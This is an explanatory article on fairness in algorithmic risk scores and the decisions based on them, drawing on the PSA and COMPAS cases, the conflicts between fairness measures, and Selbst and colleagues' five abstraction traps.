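# Algorithmic predictions and final decisions: fairness when people act on scores

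## Scores, decisions and the measures of fairness

Courts, banks, employers and welfare agencies often have to act before they know something important, such as whether a defendant will return to court or a borrower will repay a loan. Many of them now use a prediction model, a statistical procedure that estimates the unknown fact from records about the person. Its output for one person is a score, usually a probability or a risk category. The final decision is the action someone then takes, such as a judge releasing or detaining a defendant, or a loan officer granting or refusing a loan.

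Research on algorithmic fairness examines whether predictive models work differently for different groups, such as black and white defendants, and whether any difference is justified. Mitchell, Potash and colleagues (2018), in *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness*, trace this question to the 1960s, when psychometricians were studying the fairness of educational tests. Most modern measures compare a model's output with what people later did. But a result about the scores may not hold for the final decisions, because people, rules and institutions affect how the scores are used.

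### One pretrial case, step by step

Suppose the police arrest a man in Dane County, Wisconsin, where researchers began a randomised trial of a risk score in 2017. At his first appearance hearing, a judge decides whether to release him while his case is pending, and on what terms. No court has found him guilty, so there is broad agreement that he should stay in jail only if releasing him carries enough risk.

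First, employees of the Clerk's office search online records and calculate the defendant's Public Safety Assessment (PSA), according to Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020) in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*. APPR's *How the PSA Works*, the official description from an initiative that helps courts use the tool, lists nine factors, which include age, pending charges, past convictions and missed court dates, but not race or gender. Each factor carries points based on how strongly it is linked to an outcome. The totals become a score from 1 to 6 for missing court, another from 1 to 6 for a new arrest, and a yes-or-no flag for a new violent arrest.

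The PSA predicts arrest, which is not the same thing as crime. Mitchell and colleagues point out that if the police are more likely to arrest members of one group for the same conduct, that group will look more criminal in the data. The PSA's scores, which run from 1 to 6, also don't correspond to fixed probabilities. In the places where its developers built and tested it, people with a score of 1 had about a 90% chance of success on release, but APPR's *Guide to the Release Conditions Matrix* warns that a court adopting the tool cannot know its own rate until it has gathered local data.

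The next step is a recommendation to take a particular action. The PSA does not include one. Local officials, usually including judges, prosecutors and defence lawyers, write a table that matches scores to conditions of release, and they can include other considerations. For example, a person with no criminal history who is charged with first-degree violence will score very low, so many jurisdictions tell judges to consider stricter conditions for such charges whatever the score. In Dane County, a formula combines the three scores with other information to recommend either a signature bond, which is a signed promise to return, or cash bail, which is money the man must deposit before he can leave.

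The judge then makes the final decision, and has more information than the printout. Imai and colleagues list a police officer's sworn account of the incident, sometimes details from the defence about the defendant's job, family and years in the area, and sometimes further information from the prosecutor. The judge's decision rule, which is how the judge turns all this information into an order, may never be written down. Dane County judges choose mainly between a signature bond and varying amounts of cash bail; elsewhere the options may include supervised release or detention. Fairness research often reduces these options to "release or detain".

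The order alone does not determine whether the man spends that night in jail. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, note that some people pay their cash bail and are released, while others with a signature bond stay in jail because immigration or other authorities have asked the jail to hold them. The outcomes come later. Among the 1,891 Dane County cases that Imai and colleagues analysed, about 29% involved a missed court date, 28% new criminal activity and 6% new violent criminal activity.

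The judge's order often differed from the recommendation. In the 943 cases in which the judge did not see the PSA, Ben-Michael and colleagues report that the formula would have recommended cash bail for 344 people. The judge imposed it on 238 people, 149 of whom were among the 344. In the 948 cases in which the judge saw the PSA, the formula recommended cash bail for 335 people and the judge imposed it on 243. A fairness audit of the recommendations would therefore have covered different burdens from the ones people actually bore.

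### Three families of fairness measures

The usual fairness measures are defined using four variables. *A* is the group a person belongs to, *S* is the score, *D* is the final decision, and *Y* is the outcome, with *Y* = 1 if the predicted event happens. For a defendant, *Y* = 1 means an arrest after release and *D* = 1 means detention. Most group fairness measures belong to one of three families.

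Independence holds when the score, or the decision, has the same distribution in every group. For decisions about pretrial detention, this means that if 30% of one group goes to jail before trial, 30% of every other group does too.

Separation holds when, among people with the same outcome, each group has the same distribution of scores or decisions. Of the defendants who would not be arrested again, equal shares of each group get a high score or go to jail, and likewise for those who would be. With a yes-or-no label or decision, separation means error-rate parity, which is equal false positive rates and equal false negative rates across groups. The false positive rate is the share of people with *Y* = 0 who get a positive label or decision, and the false negative rate is the share of people with *Y* = 1 who get a negative one.

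Sufficiency holds when people with the same score, or the same decision, have the outcome equally often in every group. Calibration is a stricter version for scores. For example, among people with a score of 0.7, the outcome must occur 70% of the time in each group. For a yes-or-no label, one part of sufficiency is predictive parity, which requires the share of flagged people who turn out to have the outcome (the precision) to be the same in each group.

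| Family | For the prediction | For the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Independence | $P(S=s \mid A=a)=P(S=s \mid A=b)$ | $P(D=d \mid A=a)=P(D=d \mid A=b)$ |
| Separation | $P(S=s \mid Y=y, A=a)=P(S=s \mid Y=y, A=b)$ | $P(D=d \mid Y=y, A=a)=P(D=d \mid Y=y, A=b)$ |
| Sufficiency | $P(Y=1 \mid S=s, A=a)=P(Y=1 \mid S=s, A=b)$ | $P(Y=1 \mid D=d, A=a)=P(Y=1 \mid D=d, A=b)$ |

Researchers use the measures in both columns, often under the same names. Scantamburlo, Baumann and Heitz (2023), in *On Prediction-Modelers and Decision-Makers*, observe that some researchers define separation with a symbol for the prediction and others with a symbol for the decision, and that those who use the prediction implicitly assume that each prediction leads to one specific decision. They also hold that only the whole decision system can properly be fair or unfair.

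If each score led to only one action, and each action came from only one score, the columns would be the same. They can differ even when a machine applies a single cut-off to everyone. For example, a perfectly calibrated model might give only two scores above the cut-off, 0.6 and 0.9. In one group, 80 of every 100 people above the cut-off score 0.6, and in the other group only 20 do. The score satisfies sufficiency, but the decision does not, because its precision is 66% in the first group and 84% in the second. When a judge also reads police reports and listens to lawyers, *D* is no longer a function of *S*.

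Mitchell and colleagues connect the families of fairness measures with different points of view. Separation suits the person being assessed, who wants the same treatment as anyone else who would behave the same way. Sufficiency suits the decision-maker, who has the score but cannot yet know the outcome. Independence is useful where the outcome is badly measured or unobserved, because it can be checked without *Y*. For example, a city can count its detained residents by race, but it cannot observe which of them would have stayed out of trouble if released.

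### The COMPAS dispute

These differences became a public dispute in 2016 over COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions), a tool that the company Northpointe, now Equivant, sold to courts. The newsroom ProPublica obtained the scores of people whom Broward County, Florida, had assessed in 2013 and 2014, kept those from the pretrial stage, and matched them with later arrest records. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* counts any score above 4, on a scale of 1 to 10, as "higher risk" and any new arrest within two years as recidivism.

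Among black defendants who were not arrested again, 805 of 1,795 had a higher-risk label, a false positive rate of 45%. Among white defendants who were not arrested again, 349 of 1,488 had that label, a rate of 23%. The false negative rate was higher for white defendants, as 48% of those who were arrested again had a low-risk label, compared with 28% of black defendants. ProPublica concluded that the tool was biased against black people.

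Northpointe answered that a higher-risk label meant nearly the same thing for both groups. ProPublica's own tables support this, since 63% of black defendants and 59% of white defendants with the label were arrested again. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, also checked the data and found the scores approximately calibrated. Northpointe had measured sufficiency and ProPublica had measured separation, and both had the arithmetic right. The statistician Andrew Gelman told ProPublica that the system might be unbiased from the sentencer's perspective and still biased from the defendant's.

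The two denominators are easy to confuse. In that same reply, ProPublica described the 45% and 23% as shares of *higher-risk* defendants whom the tool had misclassified, but they are shares of the people with no new arrest. The shares of higher-risk defendants who were misclassified are 37% for black defendants and 41% for white ones, so the larger share is for white defendants.

Two objections to ProPublica's numbers do little to weaken its finding of unequal error rates. Chouldechova found unequal error rates across the range of cut-offs, including the 7 preferred by some critics who thought ProPublica's cut-off of 4 was too low. ProPublica also made a mistake in assembling the data. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) puts the two-year rearrest rate at 36.2%, compared with 45.1% in the original dataset. The correction changes the precision figures but has little effect on the false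 positive and false negative rates.

Broward County used COMPAS mainly to help decide who would stay in jail before trial, but neither side of the dispute examined what the judges decided. The tables compare risk labels only with later arrests, so a "false positive" here is a person with a higher-risk label and no new arrest. These counts don't show how many of the 805 a judge detained, or how many went home the same day.

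### Why the measures conflict

A better tool could not have satisfied both sides while the groups had different base rates. A group's base rate is the share of its members who have the predicted outcome. In ProPublica's data, it was 51% for black defendants and 39% for white defendants.

The reason is short enough to work out by hand. Let *p* be the base rate. A classifier flags some share of the people who will have the outcome, its true positive rate (TPR). Precision (PPV) fixes how many mistakes come with these correct flags: at 75%, one wrong flag for every three right ones. Divide the wrong flags by everyone without the outcome, and the result is the false positive rate (FPR):

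$$\text{FPR}=\frac{p}{1-p}\times\frac{1-\text{PPV}}{\text{PPV}}\times\text{TPR}$$

Chouldechova used this identity to explain the COMPAS figures. If two groups have the same precision and the same true positive rate but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ. Here is an invented case in which each group has 1,000 people, a precision of 75% and a true positive rate of 60%.

| | Base rate 50% | Base rate 20% |
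|---|---|---|
| People with the outcome | 500 | 200 |
| Correct flags (60% of them) | 300 | 120 |
| Wrong flags | 100 | 40 |
| Precision | 300 / 400 = 75% | 120 / 160 = 75% |
| People without the outcome | 500 | 800 |
| False positive rate | 100 / 500 = **20%** | 40 / 800 = **5%** |

A person without the outcome is four times as likely to be flagged in the first group as in the second, although a flag is equally reliable in both. Closing that gap would make the groups unequal on another measure. If the second group's false positive rate rose to 20% and its true positive rate stayed at 60%, its precision would fall from 75% to 43%. If instead the first group's false positive rate fell to 5% and its precision stayed at 75%, the classifier would catch only 15% of the people in that group who have the outcome, compared with 60% in the second. Independence also fails in the table, since the classifier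 flags 40% of the first group and 16% of the second.

The conflict arises even when scores are not cut into two categories. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves that three conditions can hold together only if the groups have equal base rates or prediction is perfect: calibration within each group, an equal average score across groups among people with the outcome, and an equal average score across groups among people without it. All three can hold approximately only when one of those special cases approximately holds. The theorem covers any way of assigning scores, so replacing the software with a panel of experts would not remove the conflict.

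How much the theorem implies about fairness itself is debatable. Green and Hu, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* entry, object that treating a clash of statistics as an impossibility of fairness is "mistaking the map for the territory". The theorem shows that certain equalities cannot hold together, but that is no reason to think justice requires any of them.

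The same arithmetic applies to final decisions, provided that *Y* now means what a person would do if released. But the decisions may satisfy a different measure of fairness from the labels. Suppose a judge detains everyone with a flag in the second group. In the first group, the judge knows enough about the defendants to release 75 of the 100 with wrong flags, and detains everyone else who was flagged. Detention now has a false positive rate of 5% and a true positive rate of 60% in both groups. The decisions therefore satisfy error-rate parity, which the labels violated, but they lose predictive parity because precision in the first group has risen to 92%. A different judge might follow every flag in the first group and release half of the flagged people in the second, picked without regard to risk. The false positive rates for detention would then be 20% and 2.5%, an eightfold gap from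 the same labels.

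## The five abstraction traps

An analysis that covers only the risk labels leaves out the judge who acts on them. Computer scientists call this kind of omission "abstraction" and normally regard it as a skill.

An abstraction lets people use something without knowing the details underneath it. According to Communications of the ACM's *Abstractions*, engineers learned to control very complex systems by organising software into hierarchies of modules, each responsible for a small set of operations.

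In *Abstraction in Computer Science*, Colburn and Shute (2007) distinguish information hiding from information neglect. A programmer who uses a ready-made procedure to find a square root needs to know only its input and output. The procedure hides the steps in between, but the computer still carries them out, and another programmer can rewrite them as long as the procedure still returns the promised result. Neglect means dropping a detail because it is irrelevant to the problem, as a mathematician ignores the colour of a right triangle. Colburn and Shute warn that programmers can seldom neglect people, because users are unpredictable and their behaviour affects how the software works.

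Neither kind of abstraction suits a judge. A judge's response to a score of 5 can't be specified in advance the way a square-root procedure's output can. The judge's choice also isn't an irrelevant detail, because it determines whether a defendant goes to jail.

Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019), in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, argue that research on fair machine learning regularly makes this mistake. Almost all papers that define or guarantee fairness, they say, consider only a model and its inputs and outputs. But fairness and justice, in their view, are properties of social and legal systems, such as employment or criminal justice, and a model is only one component of such a system. Calling the model fair on its own is therefore a category error, because it applies a concept to the wrong kind of thing. The computer scientist Narayanan (2026) takes a similar view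 in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, but philosophers have disputed Selbst and colleagues' conclusion.

Selbst and colleagues divide the error into five abstraction traps, each a way of leaving out part of the social setting that fairness depends on. They illustrate the traps with examples, mostly from pretrial risk assessment, but don't count how many papers fall into each one.

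### The framing trap

People fall into the framing trap when they fail to model the entire system in which fairness has to hold. A frame is what an analysis includes. In the algorithmic frame, developers have already chosen the data that will represent people and the outcome to predict, and they ask only how well the model links the two. Selbst and colleagues hold that nobody can even define fairness within this frame. In the data frame, researchers also question those choices. They might ask whether arrest records exaggerate one group's offending, or adjust the training data before they fit a model. Much fairness research uses this frame, but it still treats bias as a mathematical problem. The sociotechnical frame adds the people and institutions that act on the output. For a pretrial hearing, researchers using this frame would judge fairness by the court's orders rather than by the model's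 risk estimates.

Selbst and colleagues imagine a tool that is guaranteed to keep the racial disparity in treatment below a stated percentage if a court uses certain thresholds. Such a guarantee can fail when judges override the tool's recommendations. Suppose a tool recommends release for exactly 60% of each of two groups. The judge follows every recommendation to detain, but overrides 10% of the release recommendations in group A and 25% in group B.

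| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Defendants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Release recommendations | 600 | 600 |
| Overrides of those recommendations | 60 | 150 |
| People released | 540 | 450 |
| Release rate | **54%** | **45%** |

The recommendations satisfy independence, but the final decisions miss it by nine percentage points. An auditor who checked only the tool would find no disparity.

More generally, suppose the tool recommends release for a share *r* of a group. The judge detains a share *h* of those people anyway, and releases a share *l* of the people with a recommendation to detain. The release rate is then:

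$$r(1-h)+(1-r)\,l$$

The guarantee covers only *r*. Here *r* is 0.6 and *l* is zero in both groups, so any difference in *h* between the groups produces a disparity in release. The judge could cancel the disparity by releasing 90 of the 400 people in group B who were recommended for detention, but nothing in the tool makes the judge do so.

An unprejudiced judge could produce the same figures. Suppose the tool recommends release for scores from 1 to 4, and a cautious judge releases only people with scores from 1 to 3, whatever their group. If 6% of group A and 15% of group B score exactly 4, the release rates are again 54% and 45%. Selbst and colleagues call this a "shifted" threshold and warn that it can make the fairness guarantee much weaker. If the judge's overrides are also biased towards certain types of case, the guarantee may be worthless. The Dane County judge often departed from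 the formula, so it isn't safe to assume that judges will always follow the tool.

The proposed remedy comes from science and technology studies (STS), a field that examines how technical and social arrangements shape each other. *Technology and Heterogeneous Engineering*, a 1987 work by the sociologist Law, uses the term heterogeneous engineering for the work of holding people, objects and natural forces together so that a technology functions. Law's example is Portuguese seafaring. A Mediterranean galley needed so many rowers that it could not go far from supplies of food and water, so it could not reach the Saharan coast beyond Cape Bojador. Sailors eventually got past the cape and back with a magnetic compass, a ship that needed no rowers and a route that used unfavourable winds.

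For courts, the approach includes judges, local incentives and legal rules in the analysis from the start. Selbst and colleagues compare a designer who leaves these out to a company that designs a mobile phone without knowing about data plans, satellites or regulators.

### The portability trap

Programmers value reusable code, and machine learning makes reuse easy. A method for sorting cases into two classes will run just as well on defendants, borrowers and job applicants, because each time it takes in data and outputs a prediction. The portability trap is the failure to understand that a tool designed for one social setting may be misleading, inaccurate or harmful in another. Selbst and colleagues show that this trap also applies to fairness methods, singling out a well-regarded paper that describes a "fair wrapper" to put around any classifier.

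Every fairness method rests on assumptions about the world. One common assumption is that the recorded data are close to the facts that matter. Another is that the groups are, on the whole, alike in ways relevant to the task. If one group has more recorded arrests, someone who trusts the records will infer a real difference in conduct, while someone who assumes the groups are alike will suspect that the records are skewed. A method built on either assumption can do harm where that assumption is false.

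Even two courts may differ enough that a tool built for one causes problems in the other, which is why a court that adopts the PSA needs local data. Statistical techniques for transferring models between settings represent a new setting only as a change in how features and outcomes are distributed. Selbst and colleagues think this leaves out too much of what changes between institutions. Avoiding the framing trap also makes a tool less portable, because the more closely a designer models one court's judges and rules, the less the tool will suit another court.

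"Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems" proposes a remedy based on the work of the anthropologist Madeleine Akrich, who studied why French-designed light bulbs and generators failed in West Africa. The engineers had not considered how villages might share a generator, or how people metered and paid for electricity. Akrich used the word "script" for the expectations about use that designers build into an object. Developers of fairness tools can write their scripts down, so that others know what the code is for and where it may fail. Labeling portable code "fair" instead encourages people to adopt it without checking whether the script fits.

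General-purpose AI is an extreme case of this problem. Researchers broadly agree that fairness depends on context, but a general-purpose model by definition serves many contexts, as Raman, Shen and colleagues (2025) observe in *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI*. They recommend that providers disclose whom they serve and study how their development choices affect fairness downstream, so that people can later act with knowledge of the context.

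Fairness research itself may also not apply well beyond the populations studied. *From Web(logs) to Web(AI)* (2026) cites a count in which 84% of the studies at FAccT, a leading conference on fairness in computing, covered only Western populations.

### The formalism trap

The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission's guideline compares the rates at which an employer selects people from different groups and treats a ratio below 80% as a sign of possible discrimination. If 54% and 45% were hiring rates, the ratio would be 83% and the employer would pass. In 2015 researchers turned the guideline into a formal measure of bias called disparate impact. Two of them, Friedler and Venkatasubramanian, also co-wrote "Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems," which describes what such a formula leaves out. In American law, a low ratio only begins the inquiry. The employer can answer that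 its selection method is related to the job and consistent with business necessity, and the plaintiff can then try to show that the employer refused an equally effective alternative that discriminated less.

The formalism trap is the failure to account for the full meaning of social concepts such as fairness, which mathematics cannot settle. Fairness is partly procedural. An employer who fires someone because of their race breaks the law, while one who fires the same person for another reason may not, although the outcome is the same. Fairness also depends on context, because people draw distinctions all the time and only knowledge of a particular society shows which ones are wrongful. It is politically contested too. Legislators, courts and campaigners change what counts as discrimination, so Selbst and colleagues argue that developers who fix a definition in code take a side without any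 public process.

Someone who accepts mathematical definitions of fairness still has to choose among them, and the proofs that the common measures conflict don't show which to choose. A CV screen that wrongly rejects an applicant denies them the chance of an interview, while wrongly accepting one wastes a little of the employer's time. In criminal justice, a false positive can keep a person in jail. Anyone deciding which errors to equalise therefore needs to know how those errors affect people in that setting.

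As a remedy, Selbst and colleagues draw on the sociologist Trevor Pinch and the historian Wiebe Bijker, who studied how inventions settle into a standard form. An invention first goes through a period of interpretive flexibility, when different social groups have different ideas of the problem it should solve. Closure comes when the influential groups consider the problem solved, sometimes because they have redefined it to fit a solution they already have. This could happen with fairness if developers come to believe that a system is fair because it contains a mathematical model of fairness.

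Software companies and researchers have more influence over closure than the people the tools score. Selbst and colleagues therefore want researchers to keep the definition open until the tools address the concerns of more groups, and to work with advocacy organisations or directly with the people affected. For courts, they suggest a formal process that lets a defence lawyer contest a score before the judge, based on an error in the data or the client's particular circumstances.

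### The ripple effect trap

The ripple effect trap is the failure to understand how a new technology changes the behaviour and values of the system it enters. For example, before a county adopts a risk score, probation officers may advise the judge from their own observations of the defendant. Afterwards, the judge also sees the score. Some judges may defer to it because it looks rigorous, and others may resist a private company's influence over their work.

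The override rates of 10% and 25% can therefore change over time. A judge may override often in the first month and rarely after a year, or the other way round. A disparity measured at launch can therefore go out of date even if the software stays the same.

A score can also change which values guide a decision. At sentencing, a risk score helps identify people likely to reoffend, which serves incapacitation (preventing crime by locking people up). Selbst and colleagues list six other purposes of punishment, including rehabilitation, deterrence and retribution. A judge has no score for those and may come to give them less weight. Selbst and colleagues present this as a possible effect that needs study, and they report no measurement of it.

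STS researchers have seen some ripple effects often enough for designers to look out for them. One is reinforcement politics, in which existing groups use a new technology to strengthen their own position. The sociologist Steve Barley studied two hospitals that introduced CT scanners and found that radiologists and technicians made the machines part of an existing struggle over who could operate them and interpret the results. Judges, clerks and technical experts could fight over a risk score in the same way.

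Another common ripple effect is reactivity, in which people change their behaviour because they are being measured. COMPAS relied partly on a questionnaire that included a question about how many of the person's friends had been arrested. A defendant who realises how the answer will be used has a reason to lie, and a model designed for honest answers will then give misleading scores. Decisions also change the records used to train later models.

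Officials can even reverse a tool's purpose. A county might adopt a score to jail fewer people, then elect a government that uses it to jail more. Selbst and colleagues advise designers to work through such cases in advance. They also recommend pilot studies, which could show before full adoption whether judges will follow the tool's recommendations.

### The solutionism trap

The solutionism trap is the failure to recognise that the best solution to a problem may not involve technology. Designers can respond to the other traps by starting with a model and taking more of the world around it into account, but this approach never requires them to ask whether to build the model.

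Selbst and colleagues describe two situations in which adding detail to a model will not fix it. In the first, people are still arguing politically about what fairness means, so the model has to fix a definition that may soon change. In the second, the setting is too complex to model or depends on things that nobody can measure, and they say approximations are as likely to make matters worse as better. They give no data for this judgement, and it is a stronger argument for studying a tool before adopting it than for rejecting it outright.

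In the pretrial case, designers would first ask whether a risk assessment suits the goal of detaining fewer people. A county could instead make release the default for everyone facing a nonviolent charge, which would eliminate many of the decisions the tool informs. Designers would also need to learn whether a missed court date is mainly a sign of poverty, and whether judges are elected. They should also compare the tool with the existing process, since judges and probation officers could have been biased before they had scores. Sometimes the law has already settled whether to use a risk assessment, as in Pennsylvania, which requires one at sentencing.

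For this reason, Selbst and colleagues suggest taking the traps in reverse order. A designer first asks whether technology is appropriate at all, then whether the tool would change the problem it addresses. The designer then asks whether the tool can account for the procedural and disputed sides of fairness, and whether it fits the place where people will use it. The last step is to decide which data and people to include in the frame. Anyone who goes ahead with unresolved doubts should publish them as limitations.

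### Where to draw the boundary

Selbst and colleagues advise drawing the boundary of an abstraction around at least one technical element and one social element, such as an institution or a possible human action, and being clear about which parts are inside. They accept that including everything would destroy the benefits of abstraction. Without a boundary, the demand to include the social setting would seem to have no end, because judges rely on police reports, police work depends on budgets, and budgets depend on elections.

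This advice is only a minimum, and it doesn't help in choosing the social element. In the worked example, adding the judge reveals the gap between 54% and 45%. But suppose that release requires cash bail, and that 10% of the people granted release in group A and 20% in group B cannot pay. Then only 48.6% of group A and 36% of group B go home, a gap of almost 13 points. An analysis that includes only the software and the judge would follow the advice but miss this wider gap.

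A more useful test comes from Selbst and colleagues, who say that a designer should know exactly which decision a fairness criterion applies to. A claim about release orders requires analyzing the judge, while a claim about nights in jail also requires analyzing bail payments and requests from other authorities to keep someone in custody. On this reading, the boundary has to include any step between the score and the result named in the claim if that step might affect the groups differently.

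Finding those steps is an empirical task. Law argued against privileging social factors in explanations of technology, and held that only evidence can show which factor dominates in a given case. If a court's records showed that the judge overrode both kinds of recommendation equally often in each group, leaving the judge out would not undermine a claim about equal release rates. It might still undermine a claim about error rates, which depend on whom the judge chose to release.

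### Whether a better model would be enough

Perhaps designers could answer the whole critique by modelling the judge. Selbst and colleagues partly invite this reply by saying that a frame without a model of the judge's decisions cannot support a guarantee about treatment. A designer who knew the override rates could raise the share of group B recommended for release from 60% to 72%. The judge would override a quarter of those recommendations, so 54% of the group would go free, the same share as in group A.

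The repair works only if the judge keeps overriding at the same rate. The extra 12% of group B are people whom the original tool rated as too risky to release, so a judge may well reject more of them. If the override rate rose to 30%, the release rate would be 50.4% and parity would fail again. A more complex model could include the judge's reaction, but the designer would need evidence of how judges respond to recommendations that no tool has made yet. A pilot study could provide some of that evidence, but only for that court and only temporarily.

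Formal models can therefore address most of the framing trap and part of the ripple effect trap, but the resulting tool fits fewer places. They do much less about the formalism and solutionism traps. Even a model that predicts the judge's decisions well cannot establish that justice requires equal release rates, or that the county should use a score.

### Misabstraction in a public tender

*Misabstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (de Troya, Kernahan, Doorn, Dignum and Dobbe, FAccT 2025) presents a later framework intended to make the search for missing context more systematic. It defines a misabstraction as a representation that omits critical information about its context and so causes problems when people use the resulting design in that context.

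They divide the sociotechnical frame into three. The operational frame covers the people who use the tool, the organisational frame covers management, training and complaints, and the institutional frame covers laws and norms. For each of these and for the algorithmic frame, the analyst names the factor that designers left out, the resulting mismatch between the design and the place of use, the limitation this creates, and the likely consequence.

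De Troya and colleagues applied the method to tender documents from UWV, the Dutch public employment agency, which wanted an outside supplier to build a system to match jobseekers to work by their skills. Six of the 17 documents dealt with system requirements. The researchers found an omission in every frame.

| Frame | What the tender left out | What could follow |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic | Any measure or minimum standard of performance, overall or by group | The system works worse for some jobseekers and nobody notices |
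| Operational | A clear way for caseworkers to see why the system suggested a match | Caseworkers cannot spot or challenge discriminatory patterns |
| Organisational | A complaints procedure connected to the system | Jobseekers struggle to get poor recommendations corrected |
| Institutional | Any reference to non-discrimination law | The supplier has no instruction to check for bias |

The omissions can also compound. A supplier that receives no instructions about discrimination may not test for it, and a jobseeker may then miss a suitable vacancy without learning why.

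This case suggests that including one technical element and one social element is not enough. The tender covered both technical and social parts of the system, and it addressed privacy and security in detail, down to the reporting of data breaches. But it omitted discrimination, a well-known problem in hiring software.

The evidence is limited because nobody had yet built the system, so the harms are predictions. UWV may already have a complaints procedure, and may well say that it follows non-discrimination law anyway. De Troya and colleagues acknowledge both points, but answer that a supplier working from the documents would not know to design for either. They also accept that their method will not find every missing factor. Here it found gaps they expected from earlier research on hiring tools, so it may work less well in a field where nobody has documented the harms.

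### Research practice since 2019

Assessments from 2025 and 2026 suggest that researchers now widely acknowledge that context matters but have changed their methods less. *Fairness Across Fields* (Valença and de Souza Santos, 2026) examined 45 literature reviews on fairness in software engineering, published between 2017 and 2025. All 45 define fairness by how results are distributed, and 19 also treat it as a formal property of the system. The difficulty they mention most often is that fairness depends on context. Yet 39 cover techniques that alter the model or algorithm, while 13 cover human-in-the-loop approaches and three cover auditing processes.

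Valença and de Souza Santos also reviewed 25 articles from the human sciences. Twenty criticise work on AI fairness for failing to deal with the complexity of social life, and seven argue that some technologies should not exist. The real contrast between the fields is probably smaller, because the human-science articles were selected partly for criticising engineers' approaches to fairness. Literature reviews also lag behind the research they summarise.

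*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026) similarly describes ordinary practice as picking a fairness measure, computing a single number on a test set and comparing it with a fixed threshold, such as the 80% ratio. Ferrara extends the mathematics to cover more of the world by adding statistical tests for small groups, and models of networks and rankings, in which one person's result depends on other people's.

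Some recent studies do include the setting or the final decision in the frame. *What Makes a Fairness Gap Actionable?* (2026) proposes that developers weigh a measured gap alongside its statistical uncertainty and the requirements of the setting before deciding what to do about it. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (November 2026) tests the decisions that people and software reach together, in an experiment where participants made parole judgements unaided, with AI advice, and with AI advice plus an explanation of its fairness. According to the paper, most earlier research had studied human bias and AI bias separately, and most tests of fairness explanations had measured only how fair the AI seemed to people.

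## Whether a score can be unfair before anyone acts on it

Suppose a county buys software that scores every defendant's risk for a year, and no judge ever looks at the scores. They are much less accurate for black defendants than for white ones, but they have not affected who was jailed or released. Some researchers hold that nothing unfair has happened yet. Others think the model can already be criticized on moral grounds, and others would first ask what the county meant to do with it.

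For models that people use, the answer affects what a developer has to check before handing over a score and what the developer can leave to the court.

### Only decisions can be unfair

Scantamburlo and colleagues argue that a prediction affects people only through a decision rule, so in their view the COMPAS model creates no racial discrimination until judges act on its scores. A bank's estimate that an applicant has an 80% chance of repaying does not by itself determine whether the applicant gets a loan. Even a machine that automatically turns each estimate into a decision follows a rule that someone chose, and a different rule could lead to different decisions from the same estimates.

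Their second argument is that predictions have what machine learning researchers call a "ground truth", an actual outcome to compare them with, but decisions don't. Once a borrower repays or defaults, the bank can compare its prediction with what happened. If a judge releases a man and the police arrest him a month later, the arrest counts against a prediction that he would stay out of trouble. But it doesn't show that the judge was wrong to release him, since a modest risk may not justify months in jail.

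This is a good reason to separate predictions from decisions, but predictions can still be open to moral criticism. If accuracy is the standard for predictions, a model can meet that standard for only some groups, and someone could reasonably call that unfair. Scantamburlo and colleagues mention the philosophical debate about whether people can wrong each other through their beliefs, but they set it aside. They treat an unjust belief as a decision rule already at work in the decision-maker's mind.

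Narayanan reaches a similar conclusion by separating two readings of the question "can algorithms be fair?" It may be about the model's statistics, which Narayanan thinks have only a tenuous connection to harm and justice. Or it may be about the whole decision system, in which case nobody can answer it by examining the algorithm. Narayanan thinks treating the statistics as the answer is effectively a category error.

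Narayanan also asks whether, if ProPublica had found no racial gap in COMPAS, it would be just to jail people for what they might do. Some legal scholars object to any detention based on predicted risk because it fails to respect people as responsible agents. Narayanan takes no side, but equal error rates would not settle the question.

"Category error" is too strong if taken strictly. Asking what the number seven weighs is a category error because no measurement could help answer the question. Error rates are relevant to whether a court treats people fairly, and Narayanan accepts that fairness metrics can be diagnostics that may alert people to discrimination in the wider system.

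A score can be faulty before anyone uses it, as in one of Narayanan's own examples. Journalists tested Retorio, a tool that assesses job applicants from video, and found that the same video scored much higher when they digitally added a bookshelf to the background. This fault makes the score invalid even if no employer has rejected anyone because of it, but it is less clear whether the score is also unfair.

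### Two questions instead of one

Beigang (2022), in *On the Advantages of Distinguishing Between Predictive and Allocative Fairness*, allows for criticism of both predictions and the decisions based on them. Predictive fairness requires that a model's errors not be biased against a group. Allocative fairness requires that the decision rule distribute a benefit or burden according to the right principle for it. A system can fail one test and pass the other.

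In the first example, a system uses only neighbourhood to score eight people with criminal records. It gives each person 0.2 or 0.8 and recommends extra monitoring above 0.7. Two of the four white people and two of the four non-white people later commit a crime. Among those who do not, the average score is 0.2 for the white people and 0.5 for the non-white people, so the model is biased. If the predictions were perfect, the rule would monitor only future offenders. Beigang assumes for the example that this would be fair, so only the model needs fixing.

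In the second example, a university predicts which applicants will get good grades. Those who would succeed score 0.8 and the rest score 0.4, whether or not they have dyslexia. The university admits two of the four applicants without dyslexia and one of the four with it. Someone who believes that dyslexia shouldn't affect the chance of a place would consider this rule unfair, and better predictions would not help. Beigang suggests a separate cut-off for dyslexic applicants. With these numbers, a cut-off low enough to admit a second dyslexic applicant would admit all four, because the three who were rejected have the same score.

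Beigang uses the split to explain why critics have found convincing counterexamples to almost every proposed measure of fairness. In Beigang's view, critics often take a measure that suits decisions and test it on predictions, or the reverse. They may also take a principle that suits one kind of good and apply it to another. Three well-known counterexamples show how this works.

- **The perfect predictor.** Independence requires equal rates across groups. Hardt and colleagues objected that this would condemn a model that predicted every loan default correctly, if one group defaulted more often. Beigang replies that independence ignores what is true of each person, so it was never a sensible test of predictions. It can only be a view about who should get loans, and someone can hold that view while accepting that the predictions are flawless.
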